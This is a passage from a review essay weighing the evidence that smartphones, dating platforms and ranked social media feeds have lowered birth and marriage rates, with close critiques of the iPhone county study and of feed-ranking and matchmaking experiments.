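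Older research on who pairs with whom gives a more favourable picture. Büyükeren and colleagues describe a study in which Günter Hitsch, Ali Hortaçsu and Dan Ariely estimated the preferences of 6,000 online daters. The actual matches closely resembled those that the Gale–Shapley algorithm would produce. The algorithm pairs people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The result suggests that online daters were already finding suitable people, so better ranking would have limited room to improve their matches. But as Bellou points out, the data did not show whether an online match led to a relationship or marriage.

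A randomised test of a dating service's ranking would be prone to interference between groups. Users compete for the same partners, so those given one ranking could find more partners just because those given the other found fewer. The service could avoid this by assigning whole cities to each ranking, if the cities were far enough apart that few people in one dated someone from another.

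## Smartphones and the fall in births since 2007

Unlike a home broadband connection, a smartphone goes wherever its owner does, including to parties and to bed. The first iPhone went on sale in the United States on 29 June 2007, and the country's birth rate began a long decline soon afterwards. Myers and Hooper estimate that the iPhone accounts for between a third and a half of the decline up to 2011. Their evidence is strongest for teenagers. However, it comes from comparing mostly urban counties with mostly rural ones during a deep recession, and several critics doubt that the phone caused the decline.

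### Counties with and without the iPhone

While AT&T was the only carrier with the iPhone, its mobile broadband network covered all of South Dakota but none of Montana, for example. Myers and Hooper compared the 914 counties that had near-full coverage with the 1,399 that had almost none. Allowing for the length of a pregnancy, they took 2008 as the first year the phone could have affected births. The table shows how birth rates changed between 2007 and 2011.

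| Age of mother | Almost no coverage | Near-full coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −13.8% | −26.0% | −12.2 points |
| 20–29 | −10.0% | −14.6% | −4.6 points |
| 30–39 | +3.8% | −1.2% | −5.0 points |

These gaps would exaggerate the phone's effect if births were falling faster in cities anyway. Myers and Hooper tried to account for this in two ways, by matching counties on their characteristics and by matching them on their past births.

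To match characteristics, they weighted the uncovered counties until both groups had the same average share of black, Hispanic and urban residents and the same Republican vote. They then estimated an equation of this form for each age group:

births = number of women × exp(county + year + β × covered + local conditions)

"Covered" is 1 in counties with AT&T coverage and 0 elsewhere, and "local conditions" include unemployment, poverty, income and house prices. A β of −0.046 means 4.5 percent fewer births.

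The estimates use synthetic difference-in-differences to match past births. Suppose births in the covered counties were falling by 1 per 1,000 women a year before the phone, while births in one uncovered county were steady and births in another were falling by 2. Giving those two uncovered counties equal weight produces a comparison group in which births were also falling by 1 a year. The method calculates such weights across all the uncovered counties, and also weights the earlier years. The table gives the average effect on births in 2008–2011.

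| Age of mother | Matching characteristics | Matching past births |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

When Myers and Hooper matched on past births, they found a similar effect for white women (−4.2 percent) and Hispanic women (−4.9 percent), but none for black women. Brown, in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up*, asks whether we should conclude that black women are impervious to smartphones. Myers and Hooper suggest that black smartphone users may have been less likely to choose an iPhone, or that births among black women were already following a different trend before 2007. The second possibility is a problem for their analysis, because the matching was meant to remove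 such differences.

To estimate the iPhone's share of the national decline, the study calculates how many births there would have been if AT&T had covered no one. The general fertility rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011, and the study attributes 2.1 to 3.2 of that drop, or 33 to 52 percent, to the iPhone. By 2024 the rate had fallen by about 15 from its 2007 level, so the same 2.1 to 3.2 is only 14 to 21 percent of the longer decline. Smartphones may have kept lowering births after 2011, but the study doesn't measure that.

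The 33 to 52 percent also counts the estimated births that women aged 30 to 44 would have had without the iPhone. Their birth rate rose from 50.4 to 50.8, but Myers and Hooper estimate that it would otherwise have reached 52.2 to 52.6. These women are about half of all women aged 15 to 44, so their missing births contribute roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the 2.1 to 3.2 attributed to the phone. Excluding those births, the iPhone would account for about 23 to 37 percent of the decline. Myers told Axios that "for every age group, we see evidence that the iPhone depresses fertility" (*The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds*, 2026). But in an appendix to the study, Myers and Hooper urge caution about the older groups and base their central claims on ages 15 to 24.

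### Cities, incomes and the recession

AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. Median household income averaged $74,000 in the counties it covered and $56,300 in the others. Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, argues that such different places cannot provide a natural experiment. Myers and Hooper, in an article for ProMarket, described AT&T's reach as "something close to arbitrary", which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

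Reweighting to match the counties' characteristics did not close the income gap, and the uncovered counties still had a median income of only $57,900. Myers and Hooper left income out of the matching because the recession was changing it, and controlled for it in the equation instead. According to Michigan Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026), the results hold up with controls for population density and the local economy. They do, but with characteristics matched, adding all the controls reduces the effect from 6.9 to 4.5 percent for teenagers and from 5.8 to 3.2 percent at ages 20 to 24.

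Few places without AT&T coverage looked like cities, so a small number of counties had to carry most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Three counties with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective size of 100 ÷ 66, or about 1.5. By this measure, the 1,399 uncovered counties had an effective size of only 77. A factory closure or a new clinic in a few of them could noticeably change the result. Myers and Hooper acknowledge this, and it is one reason they prefer the estimates that match past births.

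Neither method can remove the effects of a new shock that hit the two groups differently. The recession began in December 2007, six months after the iPhone went on sale, and Dowd points out that the housing crash was worst in urban areas. If the crash reduced births more there, the difference would look like an effect of the phone. Controls for unemployment and house prices help only if a given loss of jobs or wealth has the same effect on births in a city as in a farming county. The iPhone estimates for women under 25 do hold up when the influence of ethnic mix is allowed to change over time, whereas the estimate for MTV's *16 and Pregnant* lost statistical significance when critics made that adjustment.

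The main evidence against a general effect of good phone coverage comes from Verizon and Sprint. Neither sold a smartphone of the new kind until late 2009, when they introduced Android phones. Their coverage should therefore have had no effect on births in 2008 and 2009. All the estimates below match on past births and cover those two years.

| Carrier | Ages 15–19 | Ages 20–24 |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, with the iPhone | −5.8% | −4.2% |
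| Verizon, without it | +0.6% (not significant) | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Sprint, without it | −1.4% (not significant) | −3.1% |

Among teenagers, AT&T's coverage showed a clear effect on births, while its rivals' coverage showed none. At ages 20 to 24, Sprint's coverage had a false effect about three-quarters as large as AT&T's real one. Verizon's coverage also had significant false effects of 3 to 5 percent among women aged 25 to 39. Myers and Hooper nonetheless summarise these tests as null and wrote in ProMarket that the rivals' coverage "did nothing to births", which is true only of teenagers.

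They also point to births in 2011, after the rivals had Android phones. Births to women under 25 were almost 8 percent lower where Sprint had coverage, but Verizon's coverage had no significant effect in either age group, even though Verizon had promoted its first Android phone with a campaign costing about $100 million. If smartphones were the cause, the effect should have appeared on both networks.

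The tests on rival carriers also can't rule out the recession as the cause. They use only counties outside AT&T's territory, which are mostly rural, so they would not detect a shock that was worse in cities. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also "predicts" home foreclosures, which the iPhone could not have caused. If it does, the recession probably caused the fall in births too.

In another check, Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis without counties that had much T-Mobile coverage, which left 369 covered counties, most of them more rural. Births still fell by 4 to 5 percent among teenagers and by nearly 4 percent at ages 20 to 24. So the result does not come entirely from big cities, but these effects are little more than half the size of the main ones. Either the phone mattered more in cities or something else about cities explains part of the original estimate.

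### The decline that began in 2006

Births to young women in the covered counties started falling relative to the matched counties in 2006, a year before the iPhone went on sale. Myers and Hooper think this early fall explains why the estimates from their two methods differ by a factor of about two. When they match counties on characteristics, they measure the effect from the level of births in 2007, whereas matching on past births builds the earlier decline into their forecast of births without the phone. They consider the larger estimates more credible. But it is odd that allowing for the earlier decline makes the effect larger, because such an adjustment usually makes a later effect look smaller.

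They also ran the analysis with false launch dates between 2003 and 2006. When they matched on characteristics, the largest false effect was bigger than the real effect for 2008 in five of the six age groups, so matching on characteristics fails this test. At ages 20 to 24, for example, a false launch in 2006 appeared to reduce births by 3.9 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for the real launch. When they matched on past births, the false effects for women under 25 were small, which counts in the study's favour. However, Dowd notes that data from before the recession can't show whether a method separates the effect of the phone from that of the recession.

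The effect also appears suspiciously fast. Most babies born in 2008 were conceived between April 2007 and March 2008. By the end of that period, the iPhone had been on sale for only nine months, and the original model cost $499 plus at least $59.99 a month. Few teenagers could have had one, yet births to teenagers were already falling.

### Could so few phones do so much?

The economist Tyler Cowen's main objection was that few Americans owned iPhones in the early years. Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* puts ownership among American adults at 1.6 percent in 2008, 3.6 percent in 2009 and 5.5 percent in 2010. Cowen argued that people who find the result plausible are thinking of the phones of 2026.

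Myers and Hooper tested the plausibility of their estimates with a calculation for people aged 20 to 24. In a national survey in May 2011, 12.0 percent of women and 13.1 percent of men of that age had an iPhone. Almost all owners must have lived within reach of AT&T's network, so ownership there was a little higher, at about 14.0 and 15.2 percent. If men and women pair up at random, the chance that at least one partner has an iPhone is:

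1 − (1 − 0.140) × (1 − 0.152) = 0.27

So 27 percent of pairs were exposed. In 2011, births in the covered counties were 10.1 percent lower with past births matched and 3.7 percent lower with characteristics matched. If the whole reduction came from the exposed pairs, births among them must have fallen by:

10.1 ÷ 27 = 37 percent, or 3.7 ÷ 27 = 14 percent

For teenagers, the same calculation gives 40 to 56 percent. Myers and Hooper consider the range for ages 20 to 24 plausible if phones lead people to form couples later.

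But people don't pair up at random. If iPhone owners dated only each other, about 15 percent of pairs would be exposed, and births among them would have to fall by 67 or 25 percent. The earlier years are even harder to explain. At the 2009 rate of ownership among all adults, adjusted for coverage, about 8 percent of pairs would include an owner. Births among those pairs would have to fall by about half to account for the 4.2 percent fall in births at ages 20 to 24 in 2008–2009. People in their early twenties were probably more likely than other adults to own an iPhone, which would make the required fall smaller, but most of those pregnancies began when ownership was lower, which would make it larger.

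Myers and Hooper reply that the phone could also affect people who didn't own one. If some members of a group of friends stop going out, the others have fewer parties to go to and meet fewer partners. Such spillovers can make the required fall in births much less extreme. If a pair counts as exposed whenever at least one person in a circle of ten has an iPhone, nearly 80 percent of pairs would be exposed, and births among them would need to fall by only 13 or 5 percent. But a single iPhone would then have to change the social lives of ten people, which seems unlikely for a device that had no app store and a very slow connection in its first year.

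Dowd observes that spillovers are also hard to reconcile with the estimate of the phone's share of the national fall in births. Myers and Hooper assumed that the effect grows in proportion to coverage, so a half-covered county has half the effect of a fully covered one. If phones matter mainly once a whole group of friends has them, the effect should be small at first and grow faster as coverage increases.

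### Time with friends, sex and contraception

Young Americans now spend far less time with their friends. The figures below, which Myers and Hooper calculated from a national time-use survey, are average minutes a day spent with a friend in person, outside work and class.

| Age | 2003 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 141 | 43 | −69% |
| 20–24 | 107 | 49 | −54% |
| 25–29 | 65 | 34 | −47% |

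Digital leisure filled some of this time. Among people aged 25 to 34, time spent on games and computer leisure rose from 16 to 50 minutes a day, according to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo.

This trend is a good reason to suspect smartphones, but its timing doesn't fit the iPhone study well. Dowd points out that time with friends was fairly flat between 2008 and 2011, when, according to the study, the iPhone was already reducing births. Myers and Hooper also tried to link time with friends to AT&T coverage. They estimated a 20.5 percent fall for teenagers, but the survey was too small to distinguish this from chance (p = 0.23).

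Sex also did not become rarer in the age group with the largest estimated effect, women aged 15 to 19. In another national survey, 24 percent of them had had sex in the past month in 2002, and 25 percent in 2017–2019. Over the same period, the share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 percent. A school survey shows a decline in teenage sex, but Myers and Hooper consider it less reliable, partly because the share of schools responding fell from 81 percent in 2011 to 40 percent in 2023. But among women aged 25 to 29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 percent.

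Better use of contraception explains the fall in teenage births more easily than time spent alone with a phone does. The iPhone may have contributed to this better use by making information about contraception easier to find in private, but teenagers could already look this up on a computer, and contraceptive use was rising before 2007.

The iPhone appears to have reduced births by 3.9 percent among married women and 4.3 percent among unmarried women, and to have had almost the same effect on first and later births. If phones lower births by stopping people from meeting, they should have much less effect on a married woman who already has a child. Dowd thinks a recession explains these results more easily, because it affects families of every kind.

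### A tipping point in teenage social life

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, offer a theory of how a gradual change in technology could cause a sudden change in births. Their starting point is that teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. If a share *m* of them socialise by phone, the value of each option to a teenager is:

meeting in person = α(1 − m) + θ

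using the phone = β + δm − p

Here α and δ measure how much more valuable each option becomes when others choose it, β is the phone's basic usefulness, and *p* is its price. The taste for meeting in person, θ, varies from one teenager to the next. Each teenager picks the option with the higher value, so each choice affects everyone else's.

When people care enough about being with their friends, two outcomes can be stable at the same price, one in which nearly everyone meets in person and one in which nearly everyone uses the phone. The table shows what happens to a group that starts out meeting in person as the price changes. It uses the values from the paper's illustration (α = 1, β = 1.5, δ = 2) and assumes that tastes are centred on zero.

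| Price of a phone (arbitrary units) | Share socialising by phone |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1% |
| 1.7 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 6% |
| 1.4 | more than 99% |
| Back up to 2.0 | more than 99% |

In the model, a small price cut from 1.5 to 1.4 leads almost the whole group to switch to the phone. Raising the price again doesn't bring them back, because almost no one is left to meet in person. If the theory is right, a girl who gave up her phone would not regain the social life girls had in 2003, and comparing phone owners with non-owners would miss most of the effect.

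Hudson and Moscoso Boedo date the tipping point to 2006–2007, by which time more than half of American teenagers owned a mobile phone. They report that teenage births, sexual activity, violent crime, depression and suicide all changed course around 2007, in the directions the theory predicts. A recession could also change several trends at once, but the break in teenage births appeared in rich countries whose recessions differed greatly, and in Australia, which had none. This is better evidence against the recession explanation than anything in the iPhone study, although it does not identify phones as the cause.

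Smithsonian Magazine reports that Theodore Joyce, one of the economists who challenged the *16 and Pregnant* estimate, was not convinced by this paper or the one on the iPhone. Joyce points out that American teenage births have been falling since the 1990s. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo accept this and claim only that phones accelerated the decline.

### Hills and mobile networks

To test whether digital networks accelerated the fall in births, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used rugged terrain as an instrumental variable. In *Wide and Shallow*, they report that 10 extra percentage points of 4G coverage increased the fall in a county's teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018 by 9.8 percentage points. For home broadband, the figure was 18.9 points.

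Hills predict coverage well, so these instruments are much stronger than the one in the study of dating apps. But the estimates are too large to apply across the full range of coverage. They imply that going from no broadband to full broadband would reduce teenage births by 189 percent, and births can't fall by more than 100 percent. Hills also hinder both 4G and broadband, so terrain can't separate their effects. At most, the two results together measure the effect of digital networks in general.

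Even that requires rugged counties to be like flat ones in every other way that affects births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the same instrument to study teenage suicide and found that a 10-percentage-point increase in 4G coverage led to about 3 or 4 more deaths a year per 100,000 teenagers, compared with an average of 13.9. They take this as support for the theory, because isolation should raise suicide while it lowers births. It could equally mean that rugged counties differ from flat ones in many ways.

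Timing is a further difficulty, because AT&T began introducing 4G only in late 2011, four years after teenage births began to fall faster. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo therefore treat coverage as an indicator of how far digital technology as a whole had spread in a county, rather than as the cause of the change in 2007.

They repeated the analysis in 294 local authorities in England and Wales, where official statistics record conceptions under the age of 18 as well as births. These conceptions fell by 1.3 percent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 percent a year afterwards, and 4G coverage had a similar effect to that in the United States. Britain's health service provides free contraception to everyone, so a change in American health insurance or welfare rules cannot explain both results. But teenagers may not use free contraception even when it is available, and a rise in its use could have contributed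 to the declines in both countries.

The paper also uses data from 128 countries to argue that the effect was confined to the young. After smartphones arrived, births to teenagers fell relative to each country's overall birth rate, while births to women over 25 did not. But women over 25 have most of the babies, so their births largely determine the overall rate and can hardly fall relative to it. This comparison would therefore not show a fall that affected women of every age.

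Hudson and Moscoso Boedo conclude that American women are not simply postponing births, because those born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by age 33, compared with 2.16 for those born in 1975. That conclusion seems premature, since women of 33 may still have children and birth rates among women in their late thirties have been rising.

### Fewer couples, or fewer children per couple?

*Wide and Shallow* extends the argument from teenagers to adults. It describes people as dividing their time between many shallow connections, which phones make almost effortless, and a few deep ones, which take years of time together and fade without it. In this account, when shallow connections take up more time, people form fewer couples, and the couples they do form are weaker and have fewer children.

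To estimate the effect on marriage, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo combined terrain with the 4G coverage that women born between 1985 and 1995 had experienced at ages 18 to 25. They estimate that full coverage throughout those years lowered the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points. That is more than three times the fall in the share of all Americans aged 25 to 44 who were married, which went from 64 to 54 percent between 2003 and 2024. The youngest women studied were still in their twenties or just past 30, so some may marry later. Bellou, by contrast, found that home broadband increased marriage among people in their twenties.

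The best-known figure in the paper, 43 percent, comes from a simulation. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo built a mathematical model of how people divide their time and chose its five parameters so that it reproduced American trends in time use and fertility from 2007 to 2024. They then ran it with the price of phones, relative to other things, held at its 2007 level. They conclude that cheaper phones explain 43 percent of the fall in American fertility. (One passage instead has the model producing 43 percent of the fall with phone prices held constant, which would leave 57 percent for phones.)

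The figure lies within Myers and Hooper's range of 33 to 52 percent but does not confirm their result. The two estimates cover different periods, and the simulation assumes that phones draw time away from relationships and that fewer deep relationships mean fewer births. It can estimate how large the effect would be if those assumptions were true, but it can't test them.

The idea that phones lower births by preventing couples from forming does not easily explain the decline in Finland. Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä found in 2022 that most of the recent fall in first births there came from people already living as couples. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, by contrast, attribute most of the American decline to a fall in marriage. Their model is consistent with both patterns, because in it a loss of deep connection also makes existing couples less likely to have children. But since the model fits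 either pattern, observing one of them provides little support for it. To test the model in Finland, researchers would need to find out whether spending more time on their phones led couples to have fewer children.

The timing across countries also does not fully fit the theory. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report that countries where smartphones spread earlier had earlier and steeper falls in fertility. They report that smartphone ownership reached half of Japan's population in 2013–2014, but Brown notes that Japan's total fertility rate stayed at about 1.4 from 2008 to 2020 before falling to 1.1 in 2024. Something else may have kept Japanese births up in those years, but the spread of phones alone does not predict when births will fall.

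### A phone from before TikTok

The iPhone of 2007 to 2011 was much simpler than a modern smartphone. *The iPhone Was Not Yet the Ecosystem* (2026), an anonymous comment on the study, compares the launch dates of popular apps with the dates when the pregnancies began. The table makes the same comparison, allowing nine months for a pregnancy.

| Product | Launch | Earliest births it could affect |
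|---|---|---|
| App Store | July 2008 | April 2009 |
| Instagram | October 2010 | July 2011 |
| Snapchat | July 2011 | April 2012 |
| Tinder | 2012 | 2013 |

Myers and Hooper's data end with births in 2011. Instagram could have affected only births in the last few months of the data, and Snapchat and Tinder could not have affected any. TikTok, whose ranked stream of short videos has become the model for other apps, did not launch outside China until 2017.

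If phones were already changing teenagers' social lives before 2011, texting is a more likely reason than any feed. In 2009, 75 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a mobile phone and 54 percent texted every day. Even in 2011, only 23 percent had a smartphone. According to the comment, ordinary phones could therefore have displaced time with friends for far more teenagers than the iPhone could.

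Facebook was already ranking posts during these years, but people could read it on any computer, in Montana as well as in South Dakota. A change in its ranking would have reached covered and uncovered counties at the same time, so comparing them removes most of that change's effect. The comparison still includes the effect of the extra time that iPhone owners spent on Facebook because it was in their pockets, but the study cannot separate this from the effects of the phone's other uses.

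Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's data run much later, to 2018 for teenage births and 2024 for the simulation, by which time ranked feeds were part of daily life. But the data measure network coverage and phone prices, and a county that gets 4G gets every app at once, whether the app orders videos with a recommender or by posting date.

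## Experiments that change what a feed shows

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by giving randomly chosen users of the same app a different feed. They have done this on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit, mainly to study politics. None of the feed experiments described below measured marriage, partnership or births. A brief search, including one query of a preprint archive for this kind of trial, found none that did, though a thorough review might find one. The existing trials show how far ranking can change people's opinions and the time they spend online.

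### Switching the ranking off

By far the largest experiment took place at Twitter (now X). *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts that the company kept on a chronological feed. Twitter's researchers used it to measure which politicians' posts the ranking amplified. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study compared what people saw, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changed anyone's mind.

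During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. This puzzling result led Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, to test what happens when ranking is switched on as well as off.

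### Switching it on

In 2023 X let its users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so it could test both switching the ranking on for them and switching it off for the rest. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ.

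| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off (none significant) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Three times as many people took part in the half of the experiment shown on the right, so a lack of data doesn't explain the zeros there. Gauthier and colleagues think they occur because a ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following afterwards. Among users who had ranking switched on, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The first group's chronological feeds would by then have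 contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts.

The two groups may also have been different kinds of people. The chronological feed was not the default, so its users had to choose it, and people who do that may react differently to ranking. The researchers found similar results when they matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics, but they could not match them on personality.

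If their explanation is right, it could also apply to family content. Suppose a recommender shows a woman several accounts about enjoying life without children, and she follows them. She would still see their posts after switching to a chronological feed. A trial that turned ranking off for three months could therefore find no effect on people's wish for children even if ranking had already changed it.

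The participants in the X experiment were also about 50 years old on average, so Gauthier and colleagues would have had few births to count even if they had recorded them.

### Moving particular posts up or down

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. On X, entertainment accounts produced 52 percent of posts in the ranked feed and 42 percent in the chronological one, while news organisations produced 11 percent in the ranked feed and 27 percent in the chronological one. The effects of some of these changes could cancel out the effects of others.

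*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower change. For ten days, the researchers altered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. Some volunteers saw more of these posts and others saw fewer. Seeing fewer reduced hostility to the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

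*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial, tested whether such effects last. It randomly assigned 9,386 American volunteers to the usual ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. Most of the alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides. On average, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

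Two of the five alternatives had a significant effect on polarisation by themselves. One only reordered posts, moving constructive ones up and insulting ones down, so its effect came from ranking. The other added news stories, so its effect came partly from the new content. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy with political opponents.

These experiments suggest several reasons why ranking changes attitudes in some trials but changes only how people use the platform in others. Seven weeks of X's ranking shifted opinions about current events but not party loyalty, probably because loyalty is more settled. Reranking did reduce hostility between parties when researchers targeted the posts most likely to cause it. The effects are also small. In the six-month trial, the overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, which a trial with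 a few hundred people would almost certainly miss. Nobody knows whether a wish for children is closer to opinions about current events or to party loyalty in how easily it changes.

Ranking could also affect families by changing how much time people spend on social media, but the changes were tiny in the six-month trial. The alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 22 seconds and Reddit by 12 seconds, and increased daily use of X by 19 seconds. *The Economics of Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2024) reports that internet users spend almost two and a half hours a day on social media. Stray and colleagues could only alter feeds on desktop computers, so changing the ranking on phones might have had a larger effect. All five alternatives also kept a ranked feed, which Meta's experiment took away.

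### Leaving social media altogether

Quitting a platform frees much more time. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family, but also watched more television alone. They were happier and less politically polarised, and knew less about the news.

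The experiment supports the idea that social media displaces some time with other people. But it can't isolate the effect of the feed's ranking, because people who left Facebook also lost their friends' messages and event invitations. It could also understate the effect of a whole group of friends quitting together. Four weeks is too short to tell whether any of the extra evenings out would lead to a relationship.

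### Changing what people see on a dating platform

The closest evidence on marriage comes from IBJ, a Japanese matchmaking company whose services accounted for about 3.4 percent of the country's marriages in 2024. Members search for partners in an online list that shows each person's age in whole years, and they can filter or sort it by age. On a birthday, the displayed age goes up by one, though the person is only a day older. *Happy Birthday?* (Otani, 2026) compares members just before and just after this change.

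After a birthday, women in their thirties usually received no fewer requests for a meeting, but more of the requests came from older men and fewer from younger ones. Otani followed each request to see whether it led to an accepted marriage proposal. The number of requests that led to one fell at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, and by about 22 percent at age 35. Most of the drop occurred before couples met, because 17 percent fewer requests led to a meeting. Couples who did meet were about as likely to continue as before.

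Otani calculates that if women in their thirties had continued to display their previous age, the requests they received would have led to 12.9 percent more proposals. For men of the same age, they would have led to 6.7 percent fewer. These percentages don't measure changes in the number of marriages, because a woman who gets no proposal from one month's requests may get one from the next month's, or from a man she contacted herself. Otani concludes that age labels and filters govern "how many marriages form", but the data are better evidence that they affect who marries whom.

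The birthday changes a label, but its effect on ranking is uncertain because Otani couldn't observe which profiles each member saw. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) reports a direct test of ranking. For two weeks in January 2026, a Japanese dating service used a new recommender in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old one in Kansai and Tokai. Assigning whole regions limits interference between users, but with only one treated region, the comparison has the same weakness as the Dodoma comparison in Tanzania. Two weeks is also too short to observe marriages.

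### What feeds show about family

Ranking can change how much people see about family life only if there are posts on the subject to promote or demote. In East Asia there are many, both for and against having children. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Discourses on Childbirth and Parenthood in Popular Social Media Platforms*, collected videos on having children from TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese counterpart. They judged whether each video was for or against having children, then used a language model to classify 219,127 comments.

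| Country and platform | Videos | Videos against having children | Comments against having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Douyin | 105 | 61% | 50% |
| Japan, TikTok | 317 | 51% | 30% |
| South Korea, TikTok | 246 | 42% | 31% |

Chinese comments were mostly about values, such as personal freedom, while the cost of raising children came up often in all three countries. The percentages don't represent an ordinary feed, because Wei and colleagues found the videos by searching for hashtags on themes such as "childless", "childrearing pressure" and "big family", and different hashtags would have changed the balance.

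Videos against having children also attracted more comments against having children, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that videos influence attitudes. A simpler explanation is that the recommender tends to show such videos to people who already agree with them. Part of the link also comes from how the model classified comments. It counted approval of a video against having children as opposition to having children, so a comment like "so true" would count for whichever side the video was on.

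Other studies sample people who are already discussing the subject. *An Analysis of Social Media Discourse on Fertility Intentions*, a conference abstract, identifies nine themes in TikToks with hashtags such as #childfree, including worries about what pregnancy does to the body. *Marriage, childbirth evoke fear, not joy among young South Koreans, study finds* (Son, 2025) reports that two-thirds of posts about marriage on Blind, an app for Korean workers, expressed sadness, fear or "abomination". Such posts may be rare in most people's feeds.

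To find out what people see, researchers would have to record the feeds of a representative group of users. This is feasible, since Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that their volunteers saw. Researchers could count the posts about weddings, babies and childlessness in such a collection.

### Posts that change the wish for children

Pictures of happy families can make people want children more, at least for a few days. *Baby fever* (Cavanaugh and Nelson-Coffey, 2021) reports four experiments with 1,093 childless adults aged 18 to 35. Some saw images of parents enjoying time with their children, such as advertisements or social media posts, and others saw control images. According to UBC's *Baby fever* (2022), a university press release, people who saw the happy families reported a 22 percent stronger desire for children than people who saw the same advertisements with the child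 removed. Only one experiment tested whether the effect lasted, and the desire was still higher three days later.

A 22 percent stronger desire could mean, for example, a rise from 3.0 to about 3.7 on a seven-point scale, which doesn't imply 22 percent more births. Participants who have just looked at pictures of children may also guess what answers the researchers want. Cavanaugh suggests that the effect could accumulate as people see such images every day, but the experiments did not test repeated exposure. People who already see pictures of their friends' babies every day might respond less to another picture.

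Images of children fighting or having a meltdown on an aeroplane did not reduce the desire for children. This is some evidence against the idea that negative posts put people off parenthood. But a tantrum can be funny to people who don't have to deal with it, so the result may not apply to a video about a birth injury or the price of childcare.

Platforms rank comments as well as posts, and comments may also affect attitudes to marriage. Zhu (2024), in *The impact of the emotion of Weibo messages on the polarization*, showed 201 Chinese women a famous post in which Li Jinglei denounced her husband, the singer Wang Leehom, during their divorce, and varied the emotion in the comments beneath it. More emotionally intense comments were associated with more polarised attitudes to marriage, meaning stronger but not necessarily more negative opinions.

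Practical information can also change intentions. In *Family Policy Awareness and Marital Intentions*, researchers told randomly chosen unmarried people in Japan about 17 government benefits for families, most of which they had not heard of. They were then more likely than a control group to intend to marry, though the experiment did not test whether anyone went on to do so. A recommender could have a similar effect by showing such information to people who don't know to look for it.

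One Italian experiment did count births. In 2011 researchers gave some women aged 20 to 40 a short message about the benefits of daycare, as text or a one-minute video of children playing at a nursery, and gave a control group nothing. Galasso surveyed the women again six years later (*The Role of Salience and Memory in Fertility Decisions*, 2024). Those who received the message had on average 0.05 more children than the control group, with a margin of error running from 0.07 fewer to 0.17 more. After adjusting for the women's characteristics, the estimate rose to 0.11, which is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

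An effect of 0.11 children is too large to be plausible. A single short message would have had more than half the estimated effect of 35 years of Globo's signal in Brazil. The message also made no difference to the women's plans for children when they first saw it, or to what they knew about daycare six years later. Galasso suggests that it revived happy memories of children, especially among mothers and women who already wanted a baby, and finds larger effects in both groups. Chance is a more likely explanation, since only 333 of the original 1,503 women answered the second survey, including only 112 in the control group. Galasso describes the evidence for an average effect as weak.

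### Why surveys cannot settle the question

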